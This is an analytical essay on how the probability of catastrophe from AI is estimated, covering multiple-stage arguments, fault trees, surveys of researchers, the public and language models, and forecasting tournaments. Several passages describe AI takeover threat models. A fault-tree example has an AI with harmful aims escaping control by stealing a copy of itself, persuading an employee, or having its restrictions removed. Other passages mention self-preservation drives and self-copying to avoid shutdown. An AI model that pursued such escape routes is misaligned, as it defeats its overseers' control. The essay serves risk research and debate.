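Silver may have been right to start with a low number. On this account, his mistake was to keep each later stage at 50% even when assuming Trump had won the earlier ones. People tend to change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen.

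An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and humanity is equally likely to handle AI badly or well. If it does badly, each step has an 80% chance of happening, and if it does well, each has a 20% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 6.25%. But if the first step happens, humanity is probably handling AI badly, so the second becomes 68% likely. If that happens too, the third is 76% likely, and if the third happens, the fourth is 79% likely. The correct total is about 21%, more than three times as high. Similarly, the person who gives each of the four barriers a 50% chance is right to answer 6.25% only if 50% still seems right for oversight after science, politics and alignment have all failed.

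Yudkowsky, who calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology", also objects that an analyst may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump, for example, got round the contested convention that Silver had listed as the last stage. Yudkowsky adds that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

This objection is easy to reverse. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin above 90% and lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive. A leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, researchers need to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure. The probability of survival is then the product of the probabilities of these steps. The table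 shows the result of answering 50% to every question, with each answer conditional on the earlier steps.

| Number of questions | Risk if catastrophe needs every step | Risk if survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 6 | 2% | 98% |

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares used a shorter, three-step version of the argument from the report's appendix. He gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even 77% was slightly low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

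Soares anticipates the charge that he has committed the same fallacy in reverse. He grants that his requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also grants that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's response to COVID. His confidence therefore depends much more on this one judgement than on the length of his list. The forum writer titotal points out in a comment on the essay that Soares also leaves out a step, because he assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat us.

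*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by the forum writer TFD, argues more generally that small overestimates can add up across a list of ways to fail. If there are ten separate routes to disaster with a 1% chance each, and no two can happen together, the total is 10%. Someone who puts each at 3% gets 30%, though 3% may not seem much of an exaggeration. TFD notes that people rarely do this sum openly. They tend to say that the case for doom is "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and leave readers to add up the chances.

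*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, applies the same suspicion to a familiar warning about AI. The pessimist says that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that developers can't get all of them right the first time. The sceptic replies that if the true chance of success were 90%, each of the 24 would need a conditional probability of about 99.6%. Most people would hesitate to give a figure that high, but 95% for each would put the overall chance at only 29%. The same reasoning could have "proved" that image generators were impossible, since they have to get hands, birds and colour right all at once. A commenter there adds that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that mistakes come from treating optional stages as required or from conditioning too weakly.

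Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. He says that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no plausible alternative route. He points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying together the shares of people who pass each stage on the way to a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. That is decent evidence that chains can work, but a business can count its customers at each stage. Kaufman admits that it is really hard to imagine several surprising things having already happened, and treats this as a reason to take his own predictions less seriously.

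Carlsmith knew of these objections and checked his result with a three-step version, which also gave about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately made his answers consistent. He fairly replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. Good Judgment asked its forecasters the more useful question of whether their multiplied total differed from the figure they would have given directly. Kokotajlo's in effect did, since his six steps multiply to 44% but he put the overall risk at 65%. A gap like that shows the forecaster that at least one of the numbers needs another look, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

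### Including the alternative routes

A fault tree addresses part of this dispute because it can include both required steps and alternatives. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2016) drew one in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* for a superintelligence that arises when an AI repeatedly improves itself. The conditions that combine to cause a catastrophe include features of the AI and of the people who develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum took the structure from earlier writing and added points at which someone could intervene. They presented the model as a foundation for later estimates.

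Here is a much smaller tree with invented numbers. A catastrophe requires a system that has harmful aims (40%) and also escapes control. It could escape by stealing a copy of itself, by persuading an employee to help, or because its owner removes the restrictions. If each of these has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.4 × 0.27, or about 11%. An analyst who thought only of theft would have built a two-step chain and estimated 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%.

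Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, cites Barrett and Baum and builds a similar mixed structure for one scenario, in which a superintelligence becomes overwhelmingly powerful within about two weeks. The system must already know enough or learn the rest quickly, then turn that knowledge into control over the world and misuse it. Luuk argues that quick learning is the step most likely to fail wherever it depends on physical experiments. In a simulation, even an ideal searcher took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. This is a reason to doubt the route through physical experiments, but it offers no protection if the system already has the dangerous knowledge or can do everything it needs by computer.

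A tree for AI cannot be more complete than one for a reactor, but to build one the analyst has to specify which steps are required and which are only examples. Much of the argument over Soares's list is about this distinction.

### Giving each step a range

Carlsmith's estimates are single numbers, but he was unsure of them. Froolow's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) replaced these numbers with distributions and calculated the risk for many combinations of values. Most combinations gave a low risk, but a minority gave a very high one and raised the average.

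The four barriers from *AI Survival Stories* show why this happens. Suppose someone can't choose between the strong optimist and the pessimist. They think each barrier's chance of failing is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and that learning which figure is right for one barrier would tell them nothing about the others. The four barriers then have 16 equally likely combinations of figures.

| Barriers with a 90% chance of failing | Combinations out of 16 | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the average |
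|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 66% | 4.1 points |
| Three | 4 | 7.3% | 1.8 points |
| Two | 6 | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| One | 4 | 0.09% | 0.02 points |
| None | 1 | 0.01% | under 0.001 points |

The average risk is 6.25%, but the median is 0.8%, and in 11 of the 16 combinations the risk is below 1%. One combination accounts for about two-thirds of the average. The same person could therefore truthfully say that the risk is about 6%, that it is typically under 1%, or that we probably live in a safe world.

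The main objection to Froolow's analysis is that only the average, here 6.25%, is the probability of catastrophe and the right figure to bet on. When the steps are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, here 0.5⁴, so replacing each point estimate with a distribution that has the same average leaves p(doom) unchanged.

This criticism of quoting the median as the risk seems right to me, but the distribution is still useful for deciding what to research. If research could show whether we were in the worst combination, people could save their most expensive precautions for that case.

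The result also depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If one underlying fact decided all four barriers, the person would have an even chance of facing a 66% risk or a 0.01% risk, which averages to 33%. Carlsmith raised this problem with his own model. When he drew values at random from a range for each step, the totals varied somewhat less than when he set every step low or every step high, but he warned that the random draws missed some of the correlations between steps.

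### Using the steps without trusting the total

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers put the overall risk at 2%, but their answers to the individual steps differed so much that they should react very differently to the same news. The philosopher David Wallace thought it only 10% likely that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but was quite worried about what they would do. An anonymous reviewer thought they were 90% likely to be possible, but gave only a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the first three steps held. If both became certain that such systems were possible and kept their other answers the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to only about 2.5%. On the same assumption, Carlsmith's original 5% would rise to about 8%.

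Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ on what would follow if power-seeking AI caused a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a 38% chance that it would become an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. They could usefully debate now what would contain such a disaster, without first agreeing on a p(doom).

The steps also make it easier to look for evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including one about whether AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like that on existing models. The result won't measure how likely doom is, but it may give someone a good reason to change one of the inputs.

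The distinction between required steps and alternatives matters more for choosing precautions than the total does. In a simple chain, halving the probability of any one step halves the risk, whether the total is 1% or 50%, as long as the probabilities of the later steps stay the same. In the small fault tree above, halving the chance of theft would cut the total by only about 15%, because the system could still escape in two other ways, while halving the chance of harmful aims would halve the total. As with reactors, such a comparison can be right even if the total is wrong.

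## What do surveys of AI researchers, the public and AI models report?

Surveys ask many people for an overall estimate of the risk, without breaking it into steps. Such surveys predate the term p(doom). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Modern surveys ask for percentages, which look more exact but vary a great deal with who is asked, how the question is worded and how the answers are summarised.

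### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The main source of figures on AI researchers' views is a survey led by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full results. It appeared in a journal in 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. The team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022 and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. They offered each person $50, and 2,778 (15%) responded. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

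One question went to all respondents. They were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also received one question chosen at random from three that were more direct. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances", and another gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

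| Question | Number of answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. But different people answered the two questions, and with samples of this size a gap of four percentage points could be chance. The median doubles despite this small gap because the answers cluster at round numbers. If half of the answers to the general question were 5% or less and 47% were 10% or more, at most 3% were in between, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from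 5% to 10%.

The first question also gave a much lower mean than the general one (9% compared with 16.2%), although one would expect a higher mean from a question that asks people to assume very powerful AI. The format may explain the difference. Respondents also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes, and someone who expected humans to lose power permanently but survive might have counted that as only "on balance bad".

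### One set of answers, several headlines

The 1,321 people who answered the general question disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could accurately summarise the same answers in any of these ways:

| Possible headline | Figure behind it |
|---|---|
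| Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of catastrophe | Median of 5% |
| AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average | Mean of 16.2% |
| Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk | 47% gave 10% or more |
| Most AI researchers put the risk below 10% | The other 53% |

The mean mostly reflects how high the most worried respondents' estimates are, while the median and the share giving at least 10% depend on respondents near the middle, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.3%, and 40% of them give at least 10%. If the most worried researcher changes from 80% to 20%, the mean drops to 10.3% and the other two figures stay the same. If instead the two who said 5% change to 10%, the median doubles and the share rises to 60%, but the mean rises by only one percentage point.

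It isn't obvious whether the mean or the median is the better summary. When one person is unsure which of several probabilities is right, the mean is the figure to bet on, as in the debate over Froolow's distributions. But taking the mean of 1,321 people's answers treats each person as equally likely to be right, including those who said 0% and those who said 70% or more. The median gives less weight to the highest answers, but it doesn't show that many researchers are far more worried than the middle one. Anyone who quotes a single summary should at least give the spread as well.

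Most press coverage in January 2024 used the median. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which the direct questions included. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the fraction is low.

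People who argue for strict controls on AI tend to find the share more useful than the median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This is the lowest and least alarming of the four shares, but a reader would not learn from it that the median answer was 5%.

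The choice of summary also affects the apparent trend. On the first question, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace commented under AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon". Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026, so the latest published figures from this series appear to be three years old, and AI has become far more capable in that time.

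### Who answered

The response rate was 15%, so the result could be misleading if worried people were more willing to take part. Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, shows how much this can matter, since two of the four groups they invited had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted.

| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
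|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |

The overall mean was 18%, but people from the conferences made up about two-thirds of the respondents and only about a third of those invited. If all four groups had responded at the same rate and each group's average answer had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

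Grace and colleagues did much more to limit this problem. Besides the payment and the vague invitation, they sent several reminders and compared the public profiles of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were much less likely to respond than those in universities, but both groups had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them, since 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

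The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet AI Impacts reports that their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%.

A moderate bias is harder to rule out. On the first question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The survey would have found the same 58% if only half of the researchers contacted held that view, but 17.5% of that half responded, compared with 12.5% of the rest. The overall response rate would still be 15%. If the difference in response rates were slightly larger, the true median would be below 5%. But serious concern would be a fringe view only if the bias were very strong. Even if people who would answer 10% or more to the general question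 were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still make up about 23% of the field.

### Does knowing machine learning help?

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. The answers about dates varied with the form of the question, which suggests that respondents didn't have a firm grasp of the timing. When the survey asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years. When it named dates and asked for the probability by each one, the combined answer reached 50% at 34 years. Two nearly synonymous milestones in the same survey also got dates about 70 years apart.

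Experience makes only a modest difference to views of the risk. Of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents and 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations. If technical knowledge settled the question, the most experienced researchers' answers would probably differ more from the rest, though this doesn't show that the researchers are wrong.

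The question also covers much more than machine learning. Technical knowledge should help with the first step in Carlsmith's chain, whether powerful planning systems will be possible, and with the third, how hard they are to make safe. It is less obviously useful for judging whether governments could contain a trillion-dollar disaster. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have no special knowledge of AI, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts.

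The average of many estimates may be more accurate than a typical individual estimate, because individual mistakes can cancel out. But this works only when the mistakes differ from person to person. If most AI researchers have read the same few arguments, or all underestimate how governments would react, surveying more of them won't correct the mistakes they share.

The survey is stronger evidence of what researchers believe than of the risk itself. AI Impacts notes that people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey refutes this whether or not the respondents are good forecasters. But researchers don't necessarily share the public's fears. In the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher could consistently believe this and still put the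 risk at 5%.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Field did not ask for probabilities, so the results can't be converted into a p(doom), but they give some idea of the views behind such estimates.

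The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one group see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the other group see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge. If these are settled views of what AI is, they would help explain why some of Carlsmith's reviewers were consistently more hopeful or more worried than he was.

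Respondents agreed more about what to do. About 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk that people exaggerate may still be large enough to deserve attention.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea behind Carlsmith's argument, that power is useful for almost any goal. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

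The correlations are fairly weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship in AI safety. They know the vocabulary and chose to work on the problem, so they may account for some of the pattern. Cause is similarly unclear in the 2023 survey, where respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

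Field also ran a better test of whether information changes minds. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Those who read the warnings became at most slightly more concerned, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey and each text took under five minutes to read, so the test can't rule out that longer study would persuade sceptics. But it doesn't support the idea that they would change their minds if someone simply explained the argument.

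### The public and the lightning question

The public's estimates seem to depend much more on the format of the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, whom Williams and the institute describe as largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction. The institute gave others examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. For existential risk from AI, Grace and colleagues describe the gap between the two formats as almost a factor of a million.

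Both formats influence the answers. A box that asks for a percentage encourages people to enter a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. An example about lightning encourages people to think in hundreds of thousands. Someone might reason that human extinction must be rarer than death by lightning and choose a number in the millions without thinking about AI. An estimate of 5% is 15,000 times the chance in the lightning example, while 1 in 15 million is a fiftieth of it. The institute changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

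An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), thought the size of the effect had surprised everyone involved. The employee expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities.

AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something far smaller. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. If thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest figures, but they give somewhat higher ones.

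These are good reasons to think that researchers don't mean one in a million. They are less convincing against a milder worry, that many people use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" and would as readily answer 2% or 8%. The near absence of answers between 5% and 10% suggests that few respondents were making fine distinctions. The 2023 survey tested several wordings of the extinction question but always asked for a percentage. Giving a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" format would show how much their answers depend on the format.

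*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a much smaller study, found that attendees' opinions shifted substantially after an evening talk and discussion at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The question was close to the general one from the 2023 survey, but it asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank box. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Afterwards, the median was 70% among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched.

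The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so even the first figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The increase is more informative because the audience answered the same question twice. But there was no comparison group, and the audience had just heard the case for alarm when they answered the second time, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Field's readers hardly changed their minds, perhaps because they already knew the subject better or because a short text is less persuasive than a live speaker.

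### What language models answer

On 6 November 2026 Kauk asked language models the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range for that probability, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk asked every model five times at each available reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, and averaged the results.

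| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' estimates vary far less than the researchers' do, and estimates from newer models vary less than those from older ones. The spread (standard deviation) was 3.4 percentage points for the more recent half of the models sampled and 5.5 points for the earlier half. The newer models did not give higher estimates than the older ones. At the default settings, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

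More expensive models gave higher estimates. With other factors held constant, the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% at $16. This might reflect a better understanding of the subject, since expensive models are usually more capable, but price is only a rough guide to capability. Expensive models might also have been trained on more writing by people worried about AI, or trained differently in how to discuss it. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though at the highest settings it raised the upper end of the models' ranges by about 2.7 points.

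Kauk warns that the models' estimates are not independent judgements. The models have probably learned from published surveys of experts, perhaps including the question they were answering, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models to give measured answers on disputed subjects, which could make their estimates more similar. Agreement among 241 models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the problem separately. If the published estimates are wrong, nearly all the models may repeat the mistake.

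People may also treat a model's 10% as a new opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) and then gives that answer in a survey would be adding an old average to the data, and later models might train on that too. Kauk notes that AI systems may in this way convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

The models' estimates also aren't exactly comparable with the researchers', because the models saw descriptions of four kinds of AI catastrophe in the same message as the question, and the researchers had no such list. The lightning experiment suggests that details like this can affect answers. Kauk used only one prompt, in English, and suggests varying the wording and language to see how much the models' answers change. Another useful test would be to train models without the published estimates and see whether their answers are still near 10%. Training the models would require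 a developer's cooperation, but almost anyone could test different prompts, since all 3,330 queries in the original study cost about $35.

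## Can forecasting tournaments and markets produce a better number?

People who answer a survey lose nothing if their percentages are careless. Forecasting tournaments try to fix this by scoring answers and rewarding accuracy, and prediction markets do something similar with money. Both methods work well for elections and economic statistics, but much less well for human extinction.

### How scoring works, and where it fails

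The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry.

This rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% or 50% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.25. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) uses a version of the rule to set payments, in which a forecaster receives 1 minus twice the squared error. A single score depends heavily on luck, so forecasting sites combine scores from many questions. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people on its leaderboards by how much more accurate they were than the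 crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

Forecasts of extinction can be scored on only one event, which may be decades away, and nobody can collect a reward if it happens. A forecast of 0% earns the best score if humanity survives, which is the only case in which a forecaster gets paid. Scoring meant to reward honesty therefore rewards her for saying 0%, whatever she believes.

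Survival is also very weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe this year at 1% and another at 10%. If the year passes safely, the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should now give the first a 52% chance of being right. The factor would pass 20 only after 32 such years, each an independent test.

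### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants could win prizes for good written arguments. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

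The organisers counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction. These are the median estimates for extinction caused by AI.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but about eight times for 2100. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' median for 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a catastrophe will happen, rather than whether it would kill everyone.

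The two groups' different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap between their estimates. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone replied. With AGI assumed, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

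Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this makes more sense if participants looked for support for what they already believed than if they weighed the evidence methodically. They also think participants did this more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, which fits this explanation but also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable. The paper's finding that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long term is harder to explain away.

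Other explanations are less psychological. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. He thought the organisers spread discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants. Many superforecasters he spoke to suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

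The blogger found the tournament's estimates hard to dismiss and reluctantly lowered their own estimate of AI extinction risk from 33% to 20–25%, a larger change than most participants made.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The four AI results stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three concerned language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

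| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, which accounts for most of the surprise on all four questions. Together, the results therefore probably favour the experts by a factor much closer to the ratio for a single question, between 2 and 4. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65 (the product of the four ratios), which is far stronger evidence than any number of safe years is likely to give.

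Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would also be correct about extinction every year until extinction happened.

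The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so trusting the most accurate forecasters doesn't favor any particular p(doom). The superforecasters' track record had been one of the main reasons to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. These results take away that reason, though they don't make the two figures equally plausible.

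### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive exercise, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

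At the start of the project, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% in the sceptical group and 25% in the worried group. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which shows that the disagreement can persist after a lot of careful discussion. The gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some members of the worried group.

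Both groups expected powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the 200-fold disagreement about this century is thus about timing and which outcomes count, though the thousand-year question covers many outcomes that are not existential catastrophes.

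The two groups also had different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that often followed humans' arrival on new continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the summary thought this was almost unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when they are unavoidable, and that the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this argument is too weak. The reply has some force, but the superforecasters' records count for less here because they have turned out to underestimate how fast AI itself would progress.

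### Looking for earlier evidence

Participants in the collaboration also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, including copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would respond to a real demonstration, and the worried group would relax somewhat if AI progressed for years without one. The participants' answers implied that even one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

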